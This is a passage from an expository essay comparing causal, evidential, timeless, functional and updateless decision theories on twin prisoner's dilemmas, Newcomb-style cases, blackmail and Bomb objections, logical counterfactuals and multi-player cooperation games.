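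The case also rules out some of the replies that causalists can make about Newcomb's problem. No predictor rewards a particular kind of choice, and there is no doubt about how reliable the match is. Being unsure who you are can lead CDT to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't change CDT's recommendation here. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might make its prediction by running a simulation of you. If you can't tell whether you are the simulation, your choice may cause the million to be in the box. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser, you care only about what the real chooser gets, and you are 99% sure that both will one-box. CDT then values one-boxing at about $995,000 and two-boxing at about $496,000. But each of the deterministic twins wants money only for itself. Whichever twin you are, taking the thousand gets you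 $1,000 more, so CDT still recommends taking it.

The program and its inputs settled both your act and your copy's in advance. Suppose someone made the copy on Monday and you both choose on Friday. If you send the million on Friday, it was already true on Monday that a program like you, given these inputs, would send it. Sending it does not change anything about Monday. A causalist might insist that the mismatched outcomes are still open to you because you are free to choose either act. But if you can be free to choose an act that earlier facts determined, that freedom does not show that you could choose differently from a copy whose act the same facts determined.

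Causalists can accept all this and still recommend taking the thousand. They would say that your choice on Friday is evidence about Monday but does not affect it, and that you should judge a choice by what it affects. This position is consistent. As Gallow says of Newcomb's problem, sometimes "you should be sad to learn that you're choosing rationally." But it is harder to accept when the twins know in advance exactly how much money they will end up with after each choice.

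Causal and evidential theorists can disagree even if the twins are not perfect copies. If one wears a blue hat and the other a red one, their choices may still be strongly correlated. The order of the choices also does not matter in itself. But suppose you see a light that means your copy has already chosen. Your copy saw no such light, and seeing it might tempt you to think that you may as well take the thousand. Because you and your copy now have different inputs, your choice may be weaker evidence of your copy's.

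### When your own motives already tell you

EDT does not recommend cooperating with everyone who resembles you. Nozick describes a would-be academic who chooses baseball because he fears that he has a fatal gene. This man already knows that he likes scholarship. If the gene affects his choice only through that liking, then choosing an academic career gives him no further evidence that he has the gene. EDT can therefore recommend the career he prefers.

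Ellery Eells used this kind of reasoning in 1981 and 1982 to argue that EDT recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. According to Isaacs and Levinstein's summary in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2023), your beliefs and desires are the basis for both the prediction and your act, and you can feel their pull, or "tickle", before you act. Once you have noticed it, your act gives you no further evidence about the prediction. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defense because it defends EDT against the charge that it recommends acts merely because they would be good news.

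The same can happen in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose you and your sister are equally likely to be both trusting or both wary. A trusting person cooperates 90% of the time and a wary person 10% of the time. Given your shared temperament, your choices are independent. With payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, EDT's advice depends on whether you know your own temperament.

| What you know about yourself | Chance she cooperates if you cooperate | Chance she cooperates if you defect | EDT value of cooperating | EDT value of defecting |
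|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 18% | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| You are trusting | 90% | 90% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| You are wary | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Cooperating is evidence that you and your sister are both trusting if you don't already know your own temperament. Once you know it, your move gives you no further evidence about her, so you should defect under both EDT and CDT.

Now suppose you are playing against a perfect copy of yourself instead of your sister. You know that you are trusting, which leaves a 10% chance that you will defect. Your copy shares both your trusting nature and whatever else determines your choice, so it is certain to choose the same as you. EDT therefore values cooperating at 5 and defecting at 1, just as it would if you knew nothing about your motives.

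So the tickle defense works when two players are alike only in the motives or beliefs that lead up to a choice, and you can observe them in yourself. It fails when the players are also alike in how they get from their motives to an act. To tell these cases apart, you can ask whether the other player would have the same whim if you acted on one. A sister with the same temperament probably wouldn't, but a deterministic twin would. The defense also fails if you can't observe everything that influences your decision, because your act may then reveal a motive you had missed.

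Self-knowledge causes a different problem if it makes you certain of your own move. One of the two acts then has probability 0, and the usual formula for conditional probability is undefined for that act. EDT can compare the two acts only if you have some doubt about which you will choose. If the copy is perfect, EDT recommends cooperating however small that doubt is.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidentialists also point out that two evidentialist copies playing each other get 5 each, while two causalist copies get 1 each. Lewis reported in 1981 that one-boxers liked to taunt two-boxers with "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", which makes the same point.

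Wells argues in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that this argument works only as an inference to the best explanation. Evidentialists can't assume that the rational act is the one with the highest expected return, because that would assume EDT is true. But they can start from the fact that evidentialists end up richer and argue that the best explanation is that EDT gives better advice.

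Lewis instead argued, as Gibbard and Harper had in 1978, that the predictor rewards people in advance for being disposed to choose irrationally. Two-boxers take all the money there is but find Box 2 empty, while one-boxers find it full and leave $1,000 behind. Isaacs and Levinstein describe this reply as an objection that the wrong people are being compared. Two-boxers do better than one-boxers who find the same amount in the room, whether that is $1,000 or $1,001,000.

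Wells supports this explanation with Bluecomb, a case like Newcomb's problem except that Box 2 holds the million if an observer judged that you have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box and usually leaves with $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both and usually leaves with $1,000. Blue is richer only because of better opportunities, and gives up $1,000 every time. Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are rich for the same reason. If the predictor uses brain scans, one-boxers tend to have the kind of brain that the predictor rewards.

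The comparison is less convincing for perfect copies. Blue could take both boxes and still have blue eyes, but you can't defect and still have a copy that cooperates. A causalist also can't compare the winnings of cooperators and defectors whose copies cooperated, because no defector has such a copy. The claim that a cooperator would have got 6 by defecting therefore rests only on the dominance argument.

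Lewis looked for a case in which causalists could use the taunt against evidentialists, and concluded that there was none. If evidentialists were certain that one choice went with a large reward, EDT would recommend that choice. Wells offers a case in which a fair coin determines everyone's opportunities. If it lands heads, a box contains a check for $6,000, and if it lands tails, the box contains a bill for $4,000 that you must pay. You can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Buying it seems absurd, since you get the same box either way.

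A predictor then forecasts whether you will buy the box, and sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the check and the predictor expects you to take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects you to buy. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light. You can look at the light before you choose, or pay $2,000 not to see it. If the predictor is always right, EDT values your options as follows.

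| What you have seen | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| The light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| The light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on, buying shows that the box holds the check, because the light would have been off if you were going to buy a box with the bill in it. If the light is off, taking the box for free shows that it holds the bill. So an evidentialist who looks will buy the box whether the light is on or off. Knowing this, they pay $2,000 not to look and then take the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causalist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The causalist had no better opportunities, so Wells concludes that the evidentialist does worse because of EDT's advice.

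An evidentialist could avoid the loss by committing in advance to take the box for free. Wells replies that causalists can't commit themselves either, yet they still do better. Isaacs and Levinstein object instead that the two agents face different decision problems, because they have different beliefs about their own later choices.

Gallow gives a parallel case in which the causalist loses money. There are three boxes, A, B and C, and you may take one. If a predictor expected you to take A, B contains $100 and C contains a bill for $100. If they expected B, the money is in C and the bill is in A. If they expected C, the money is in A and the bill is in B. The predictor is right 80% of the time and makes each of the two possible mistakes 10% of the time. You tell an assistant which box you want. If you name A, the assistant offers to switch you to B, and only B, for $60. CDT then values B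 at $70 more than A, however likely you think you are to switch, so you pay. In the same way, you pay to switch to C if you name B, and to A if you name C.

You could have had whichever box you end up with for free by naming it first and refusing to switch. On average you break even on the boxes, so you lose an average of $60 each time. The usual reply, that you had poor opportunities, does not help, because an agent indifferent between the boxes would break even in the same environment.

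Gallow accepts the loss and compares it to a tragedy of the commons, in which people who each act rationally ruin something they share. An agent who can't bind their future self is like a series of separate agents. The loss comes from their failure to coordinate, even if every choice is rational. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* makes a similar reply to Arif Ahmed, who argued that CDT recommends sequences of choices that are sure to do worse than some alternative. Two defectors in a prisoner's dilemma would also have done better by cooperating, but neither could bring that about alone.

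If this defense works, it also protects EDT against Wells's argument, because the evidentialist's loss comes from a series of choices too. Gallow accepts this and gives up the argument. But the defense is unlikely to persuade an evidentialist. A causalist's later self usually reasons much as she does now, so the defense treats her life as a series of dilemmas against near-copies and assumes that defecting in them is rational.

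Isaacs and Levinstein therefore look for a case against EDT in which no later choice is at stake. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to torture John. In each of two rounds, he sees a red or green light. The light has a 90% chance of being red if he faces torture and a 10% chance if he does not. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he would make the same choice whenever he saw red.

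If John is someone who pays, the red light he sees may be one he rigged earlier, so it is weaker evidence that he faces torture. In one version, paying reduces his estimate of the risk from 90% to about 87%. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, although paying can't change how the coin landed and people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't. The tickle defense does not help, because the choice itself matters, and John's earlier and later selves share that choice just as two copies do.

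The case does not show that one-boxing is a mistake. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that functional decision theory, a relative of timeless decision theory, also recommends one-boxing but agrees with CDT that John should keep his dollar. Functional decision theory evaluates acts by what depends on the output of your decision procedure. The being's prediction depends on that output, but the kidnappers' coin does not.

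## What changes when a theory evaluates a procedure or a policy?

TDT, functional decision theory (FDT) and UDT evaluate whatever produces an act, which may operate in more than one place. When a player faces a copy of itself, all three recommend cooperating, as EDT does, but their calculation looks more like CDT's. They disagree with EDT when two players' moves are correlated by something other than shared reasoning, and UDT also disagrees with it when one player can see what the other has done.

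### Setting the output of a shared computation

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) introduces the idea with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Both are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both and found no faults. You haven't worked out the answer, but someone you trust says it is either 669,186 or 669,168. You should think each calculator is 50% likely to display 669,186, and be almost certain that they will display the same number.

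An ordinary causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, can't represent both of these beliefs. If you know everything about the physical causes of two events, and neither event affects the other, the graph treats your remaining uncertainties about them as independent. It therefore implies a 50% chance that the calculators disagree. Yudkowsky solves this by adding a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. The node represents your uncertainty about a fact of arithmetic rather than a physical object, and that uncertainty applies to both displays.

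TDT treats a decision in the same way. Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma run the same computation, which takes in a description of the game and returns C or D. One node represents the output of that computation, and arrows run from it to your move and to your copy's move. With payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, the calculation goes like this:

1. Set the node to C. Both moves become C, and you get 5.
2. Set the node to D. Both moves become D, and you get 1.
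3. Return C, because 5 is more than 1.

A CDT player also sets a node and works out what follows, but the node is their own physical move. No arrow runs from that node to the copy's move, so the copy's probability of cooperating stays the same and defecting yields 1 more than cooperating. An EDT player sets no node and only revises their estimate of the copy's move.

Yudkowsky argues for the shared node on the grounds that CDT's calculation includes cases where one computation returns C in one room and D in another, which makes no more sense than 678 × 987 having one answer in Mongolia and another on Neptune. Evidentialists make a similar complaint about impossible outcomes, but his objection doesn't depend on choosing an act because it would be good news.

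### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, keep this calculation and change the vocabulary. The computation becomes a "decision function", which takes in your beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behavior "subjunctively depends" on it. In the notation used above for CDT, the formula is:

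FDT value of A = Σ P(S // F(x) = A) × u(A, S)

Here F is your decision function and x is its input. P(S // F(x) = A) is the probability that S would hold if the function returned A for that input. CDT's formula instead uses the probability that S would hold if you did A.

Ordinary causation counts as subjunctive dependence, since a clerk who writes down what a calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different. Many correlations do not count. Take the sister who shares your trusting or wary temperament. If you don't know your own temperament, EDT recommends cooperating with her. But she would have the same temperament whatever your decision function returned, so FDT leaves her chance of cooperating at 50%. Cooperating is then worth 2.5 and defecting 3.5. FDT therefore recommends defecting against the sister and cooperating with the copy. (If she also works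 through the dilemma in the way you do, some of the correlation may come from that shared reasoning, and FDT would count that part.)

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this distinction is not arbitrary by asking what a causal agent would want to commit to in advance. Before the being in Newcomb's problem makes its prediction, a causal agent would bind itself to take one box, because this would cause the being to put the million in it. It would not bind itself to avoid an act that is only a symptom of a disease. Similarly, a program that someone is about to copy would gain by binding itself to cooperate, but you can't change your sister's temperament by binding yourself to anything.

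The other player need not be a perfect copy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an opponent who does what you do 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph then needs another node for whatever causes the mismatches. Setting your output to C gives an expected payoff of 0.8 × 5 = 4, and setting it to D gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2. EDT assigns the same values when the match probability is 0.8, because the correlation here is due entirely to your decision function.

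### Players with different goals

Two players can both follow TDT without running the same computation. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as "multiply", which returns different results for different inputs, from a computation, such as 678 × 987, which has only one result. A player's goals and information are inputs, so two TDT players with different goals may be running the same algorithm on different inputs.

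If one copy sits in a green room and the other in a blue room, and neither has any reason to care about the color, you would still expect them to make the same choice. A difference in goals is harder to ignore, because each player in a prisoner's dilemma wants a high payoff for themselves. Yudkowsky imagines Mary asking what Mary should do to get the most of what Mary wants, while Norman asks the same about Norman, and these become the same question if you replace both names with "I".

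Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the online discussions of these theories, stated a condition for this to work in a game. If the game stays the same when the players swap places, along with their utility functions, the players can expect to reach the same answer.

Bill and Rose, who each prefer the other's cap to their own, meet this condition. If you swap the two people along with their caps and preferences, you get the same game. Each can therefore treat "give" and "keep" as possible outputs of one computation, even though they want different caps.

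Now suppose that Bill's payoffs are 6, 5, 1 and 0 but Rose's are 6, 2, 1 and 0. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but swapping the players now changes the game, because Rose has much less to gain from mutual cooperation than Bill does. They may still reach the same answer, but symmetry no longer guarantees it. A TDT player would need some other account of how the two computations are related.

Without symmetry, it isn't even clear that Rose and Bill should aim for mutual cooperation. If the payoffs are again 6, 5, 1 and 0 for both, and Rose always cooperates while Bill cooperates with probability q, then Rose gets 5q on average and Bill gets 6 − q. When q is one half, Rose gets 2.5 and Bill gets 5.5, which is better for both than mutual defection. Bill would prefer this arrangement to mutual cooperation, and Rose would prefer the one with their roles reversed.

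Exact copies don't have this problem, because they must both use the same probability. If each cooperates independently with probability q, each gets 1 + 4q on average, which is highest when q = 1. Players who are not interchangeable have to settle on one of many arrangements, and TDT has no agreed solution to this bargaining problem. Nesov therefore disputed the assumption that two players who know they both follow TDT will always cooperate.

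### Choosing a policy in advance

Under most theories, you update, which means you revise your probabilities when you learn something and then choose the act that looks best. Under UDT, you keep to the policy that is best by your prior, the probabilities you started with. What you observe determines which part of the policy you apply, but not which policy is best. Soares and Fallenstein describe UDT as combining this idea with TDT's idea of setting a computation's output wherever it runs. In 1994, fifteen years before Dai proposed UDT, the philosopher David Gauthier had argued for choosing whole policies.

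When both players move at once, updating makes no difference, because neither observes anything. Suppose instead that two copies move in turn. A fair coin makes one the leader, who moves first, and the other the follower, who sees the leader's move before replying. The payoffs are still 6, 5, 1 and 0, each player cares only about their own payoff, and each knows how the other reasons.

If both players update, a follower who sees C can get 6 by defecting or 5 by cooperating, so they defect. A follower who sees D also defects, for 1 instead of 0. EDT agrees with CDT here because the follower already knows the leader's move, so their reply gives no further evidence about it. The leader can predict that the follower will defect either way, so cooperating would get the leader 0 and defecting gets 1. The leader therefore defects, and both players get 1.

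A policy for this game consists of an opening move, a reply to C and a reply to D. Both copies follow the same policy, and each is equally likely to lead. Before the coin toss, the policy's value is therefore the average of the leader's and the follower's payoffs.

| Opening move | Reply to that move | Leader gets | Follower gets | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
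| C | D | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| D | C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| D | D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against a copy, the best policies open with C and answer C with C, so the reply to D never comes into play. If the leader might be a non-copy who defects, answering D with D is better because it gets 1 instead of 0. The best policy overall is to cooperate when moving first and match the leader's move when moving second. A UDT follower who sees C therefore cooperates, although they could get 6 by defecting. The leader can count on this, so both get 5.

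Ignoring observations is not enough to get this result. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an updateless version of CDT still defects against a twin when both move at once, because it treats the twin's policy as something it can't affect. It also defects when the copies move in turn. If you hold fixed your copy's policy of cooperating first and then matching, your best reply to C is D.

CDT's advice can depend on whether an agent chooses before or after it is copied. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that follows CDT and can rewrite its own program. Just before being copied, the agent would make itself cooperate with its copy, because the copy would inherit the change. After being copied, it would refuse, even with the same preferences, because rewriting itself would no longer change the copy. UDT recommends cooperating in both cases.

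What TDT recommends to a follower who has seen C is less clear. The formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* evaluates each output given "the rest of universe". If that includes the move the follower has just seen, the follower should defect. But the same post claims that TDT succeeds in Parfit's hitchhiker, a case with much the same structure. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to town only if she predicts that they will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Once in town, the passenger has already benefited, like a follower who has seen C. TDT can recommend paying only if it lets the driver's decision vary with the passenger's output, even though the passenger knows what the driver did.

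FDT avoids this ambiguity. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an observation changes which output you evaluate, but you do not hold the observed event fixed. A follower who sees C considers what would happen if the function returned C or D for the input "the leader cooperated". If it returned D, a leader who foresaw this would have defected, and both would have got 1. If it returned C, both would get 5, so the follower cooperates.

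### Optimizing the whole policy at once

Dai's original version of UDT chose outputs one at a time, selecting the best output for the input it was given. Dai's revision, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once.

Comparing complete policies matters when the right output for one input depends on the output for another. Suppose two copies are labeled 1 and 2, and each gets $10 if they make different moves and nothing if they make the same move. Having copy 1 play C and copy 2 play D is as good as the reverse. A copy that considers only its own label has no reason to prefer either move, so the copies may both play C and get nothing. If each copy compares complete policies and breaks ties in the same way, they will choose the same policy and each get $10.

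Choosing one output at a time can also trap a player in mutual defection. In the game where copies move in turn, suppose the sucker's payoff is −6 instead of 0. Opening with C and answering it with D is now worth only (−6 + 6) / 2 = 0. Consider a program that expects itself to defect in every situation, which is worth 1:

- **Changing only the opening move to C** lowers the value to 0, because the follower still defects.
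- **Changing only the reply to C** makes no difference, because nobody opens with C.
- **Changing both** raises the value to 5.

A program that evaluates one output at a time may never make either change. UDT 1.1 finds the better policy because it evaluates the two changes together. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that chooses among policies, which they say makes a difference in some games with several agents.

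### Acting against what you can see

A follower who answers C with C gives up a certain gain of 1. Critics of FDT think this is a mistake, and they use cases with higher stakes to argue the point.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, supposes that you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and you know that you will never be in such a situation again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are much less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz finds this absurd because you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

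The philosopher William MacAskill raised a similar objection in 2019 with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two boxes, and you can see that the left one contains a bomb that will kill you. The right one is safe but costs $100. A predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted you would take the right one. If she had predicted you would take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends taking the left box, because people disposed to take it save $100 and almost never find a bomb. MacAskill thinks it is plainly wrong to choose a painful death over a small fee when you can see what each box holds.

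FDT's defenders answer by comparing policies before anyone knows how the case will turn out. In Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. Someone who would pay always gets a demand and loses $1,000. Someone who would refuse gets a demand only if the blackmailer makes a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing. If the chance is above 0.1%, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, so FDT recommends paying.

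This reply explains where the recommendation comes from, but a critic can accept the arithmetic and still deny that it matters to someone already holding the letter. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

### Which agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore rely mainly on the claim that FDT agents get more of what they want. As with one-boxers' winnings, whether this is true depends on whom you compare. Among followers who have seen C, those who defect get 6 and those who match get 5. Among all players who face a copy in that game, those who match get 5 and those who would defect get 1, because a defector's copy never opens with C.

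Schwarz makes the same distinction and agrees that an engineer designing an agent should consider how its dispositions affect the choices it will face. FDT often does better by that measure. But it may be worth building an agent that will sometimes act irrationally, so knowing which design is best does not tell us what is rational for the agent.

The engineer's answer also varies with the environment. Someone might offer good options to CDT agents and bad ones to FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, because the payoffs depend on how agents decide and not only on what they do. They admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, a game might punish anyone who makes the same move as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The payoffs depend only on moves, yet that agent always loses. Dai's three-player case, in which players do better by submitting a causal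 agent than a timeless one, is another borderline case.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which an agent loses by predicting too well. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The program follows a version of UDT and can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows this, expects the program to adapt, and writes 9. The program foresees the 9 and writes 1, because any higher number would get it nothing.

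Schwarz gives another case in which FDT agents seem to do worse. You are deciding whether to have a child, and you know having one would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, you might not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells you to have the child, although your choice can't affect whether you were born. A CDT agent in your place would not have the child and would be happier. A defender of FDT could answer that a father who followed CDT would not have had a child either. But that again compares kinds of families, and you already exist when you make your choice.

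This case is hard to dismiss as unfair, because your father's choice is linked to yours by a shared decision function, just as a copy's move is. If that link is a reason to cooperate with a copy you will never meet, it seems it should also count for something when the other person chose years ago.

Schwarz suggests another way to get the benefits of cooperation: building CDT agents that care about others. If you value the other player's payoff as much as your own, mutual cooperation is worth 10, differing moves are worth 6 and mutual defection is worth 2. Cooperating is then dominant, and a follower who sees C also cooperates. This design may work well, though such an agent would also cooperate with a stranger who always defects. It also changes the question, because the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma already include everything the players care about, and it leaves open what two selfish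 copies should do.

### If the computation had returned something else

An agent using TDT, FDT or UDT considers what would happen if a computation returned C and if it returned D. But a deterministic computation has only one output for a given input. If it returns C, supposing that it returns D is like supposing that 678 × 987 is 669,168, when it is 669,186. Philosophers call "what if" statements with impossible starting points counterpossibles. Researchers working on these theories usually call the difficulty of evaluating such statements the problem of logical counterfactuals.

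Yudkowsky accepts that a TDT player imagines impossible worlds, but thinks that a CDT player does something worse. Until you finish deciding, you don't know whether your computation will return C or D, so he considers it reasonable to imagine both. But a CDT player also imagines the computation returning C for you and D for your copy, which you already know is impossible.

This argument defends supposing different outputs but gives no method for working out what follows from them. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematical reasoning, anything follows from a false statement. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then "if FDT recommended two-boxing, Box 2 would be full" and "if FDT recommended two-boxing, Box 2 would be empty" are both true by that reasoning. FDT needs a way to accept only the second.

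FDT also needs to specify whether supposing a different output in one game changes your decision function's outputs in other games. Suppose your decision function in fact defects against strangers, and you imagine it cooperating with a copy. Unless you imagine it still defecting against strangers, FDT might recommend cooperating with the copy because of what would happen in some unrelated game.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they consider it a technical difficulty rather than a philosophical one. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what a conjecture would imply before they know whether it is true. People also think about how others' predictions of them would differ if they acted differently. An FDT agent only needs to answer questions like these, not to reason about every impossibility. These examples make it plausible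 that a good account exists, at least for agents who don't yet know what they will do, but they don't supply one. In their formal version of FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on its output.

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a version of UDT that searches for proofs instead of using the graph. It looks for a policy that provably leads to the best possible outcome, and if it finds none, it tries the next best outcome, continuing down the list. This can go wrong because a false assumption implies everything. Suppose a program always returns Low, when High, Medium and Low would earn 3, 2 and 1. Since you can prove that it doesn't return Medium, you can also prove that "if it returns Medium, it earns 3". The search might then pick Medium as the program's best policy. The method avoids this error when it evaluates itself. If it proved that it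 would not return some policy, it would return that policy, which is a contradiction. But it needs unlimited power to check for proofs, and it works only where such proofs exist.

Drawing the graph is no easier, because someone has to decide which physical processes run the same function as you. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognize its own algorithm written in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two processes run the same function. A foreign calculator might put a minus sign in front of every answer we would write without one, and omit it where we would include it. Whether it computes the same function as ours depends on what the sign means to the people who use it. FDT's advice would then depend on how someone interprets the symbols, even if the machine's workings stayed the same.

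This is less of a worry for exact copies, whose workings match part by part, than for two players who merely reason in similar ways. It matters most when the advice changes sharply with the answer. If another player's moves usually match yours, FDT recommends cooperating when the match comes from shared reasoning, but defecting when an equally reliable match comes from a shared temperament. With many real people, the match will come partly from each.

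Schwarz wonders why FDT needs an impossible supposition when you could instead suppose that you are the kind of agent who cooperates, which is possible because such agents exist. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, on which you imagine using a different decision function. They reply that you would also have to imagine everyone who predicts you responding as if your actual function had behaved differently, which brings the original problem back. The proposal seems to work better for a copy made from you than for an identical program written independently, because if you had been a different kind of agent, the copy would have been too.

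MacDermott and colleagues note that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn from observation and experiment what depends on its decision function. They suggest updateless EDT as a substitute. It needs only ordinary correlations, because it values each policy by what you should expect given that you follow it. It recommends cooperating with a copy, whether the players move together or in turn. But it also recommends cooperating with the sister if you don't know your own temperament, because it counts every correlation between your policy and her move. Like EDT, it also cannot assign a value to a policy you are certain you will not follow.

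## What does each theory recommend when three players choose at once?

In the three-player dilemma with b = 3 and d = 2, you get 3 for each other player who cooperates, plus 2 if you defect. Suppose you play it once with Ann and Ben, and all three of you choose at the same moment. Evidential and causal theorists still disagree about whether the players' similarity gives you a reason to cooperate. But for evidential theorists, a similarity too weak to justify cooperating in the two-player game can be enough with three players.

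### The condition for cooperating

EDT values your two moves as follows:

- **Cooperate:** b × (Ann's chance of cooperating if you cooperate + Ben's chance of cooperating if you cooperate)
- **Defect:** b × (Ann's chance of cooperating if you defect + Ben's chance of cooperating if you defect) + d

The difference between Ann's two chances is the dependence between her move and yours, and the same goes for Ben. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that EDT recommends cooperating when

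b × (Ann's dependence + Ben's dependence) > d

With b = 3 and d = 2, the two dependences must add up to more than 2/3. If Ann is your perfect copy, her dependence is 1, which is enough even if Ben's move has nothing to do with yours. If neither is a copy, a dependence above 1/3 for each is enough. If you were playing only against Ann, her dependence would have to be above 2/3.

You don't need to know whether Ann or Ben resembles you. If one is your copy and the other always defects, but you can't tell which is which, each has a dependence of 1/2 and the sum is still 1. It also doesn't matter whether Ann and Ben resemble each other, because each adds to your payoff separately.

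CDT holds Ann's and Ben's chances of cooperating fixed when comparing your moves. This amounts to setting both dependences to zero, so CDT always recommends defecting. FDT's condition has the same form as EDT's, but includes only the dependence that comes from a shared decision function.

### Why weak correlations can count for more

In a giving-form dilemma with n players, the average dependence must exceed d / (b × (n − 1)). Cooperating lowers your payoff by d however many players there are, but each extra player who cooperates raises it by b. With b = 3 and d = 2, the average must exceed 0.67 with two players, 0.33 with three and 0.07 with eleven.

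Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a twenty-player game, adapted from Hofstadter, in which cooperating gives $2 to each other player and defecting gives $5 to oneself. An average dependence of about 0.13 is enough to favor cooperating. Two perfect copies of you among strangers would not be enough, because their cooperation would bring you only $4, less than the $5 from defecting. You would need at least three copies.

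Adding players doesn't strengthen the case for cooperating if what a player gives up by cooperating rises with their number. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) describes a game proposed to twenty friends, in which each player's single move counted against all nineteen others, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so a defector gained something from every opponent. Cooperating has the higher conditional expected payoff only if the probability that another player's move matches one's own exceeds 0.714, the same threshold as with one opponent.

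In a public goods game with a fixed multiplier, cooperation is harder to justify when there are more players. With a multiplier of 1.8, a contribution of 5 gives each player 3 in a three-player game but only 0.45 in a twenty-player game, and the average dependence needed to justify cooperation rises from 0.33 to 0.53.

### Copies, defectors and people who are somewhat alike

The table shows what each theory recommends that you and any copies of you do in three versions of the game, with b = 3 and d = 2.

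| The players | CDT | EDT | TDT, FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | Defect | Cooperate, for 6 instead of 2 | Cooperate, for 6 instead of 2 |
| Two copies and an independent defector | Defect | Cooperate, for 3 instead of 2 | Cooperate, for 3 instead of 2 |
| Three loosely similar people | Defect | Cooperate if the dependences add up to more than 2/3 | Cooperate if the dependences due to shared reasoning add up to more than 2/3 |

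When two copies face an independent defector, their cooperation also raises the defector's payoff from 2 to 8. If the copies defected instead, each would get 1 less and the defector would get 6 less. The defector's higher payoff matters if payoffs determine how many players of each kind there are in the next generation, but in a single play it gives the copies no reason to defect.

A defector can still change the recommendation if cooperation is worth less. With b = 1.5 and d = 2, three copies would cooperate and get 3 each instead of 2. Two copies facing a defector would get only 1.5 each by cooperating, so they would defect and get 2.

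Suppose Ann and Ben are loosely similar to you, and each has a 70% chance of cooperating if you cooperate and a 30% chance if you defect. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 and defecting is worth 3 × 0.6 + 2 = 3.8, so EDT recommends cooperating. Against Ann alone, cooperating would be worth 2.1 and defecting 2.9, so EDT would recommend defecting. Suppose also that half of each player's 40-point difference comes from a temperament they share with you and half from shared reasoning. FDT counts only the half from shared reasoning, which is 20 points per player. Cooperating therefore gains you 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 you give up by not defecting, so FDT recommends defecting.

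The player you help can be different from the player who helps you. Oesterheld imagines six players in a circle, each of whom can either give $5 to the next player or take $2. Suppose the player after you always takes the $2, but the player before you is a copy of you. EDT recommends giving, because if you give, your copy will too, and you will receive $5.

### When choosing alike is not enough

Some games reward copies for doing different things. Suppose each of three copies may volunteer for a prize. If exactly one volunteers, it wins the prize; otherwise, nobody gets anything. This is a small version of Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, in which a trillionaire offers twenty "leading rational thinkers" a billion dollars, which goes to whoever sends a telegram, provided that exactly one person does.

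The copies get nothing if they all volunteer or all hold back. CDT recommends volunteering, because it can never lower your own payoff and might win you the prize. Three copies that follow CDT would therefore all volunteer and get nothing.

The copies can do better by all randomizing in the same way. If each volunteers with probability p, the chance of exactly one volunteer is 3p(1 − p)². This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 4/9. Each copy then has a 4/27 (about 15%) chance of winning. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, show that with n players the best probability is 1/n. With twenty players, somebody wins about 38% of the time.

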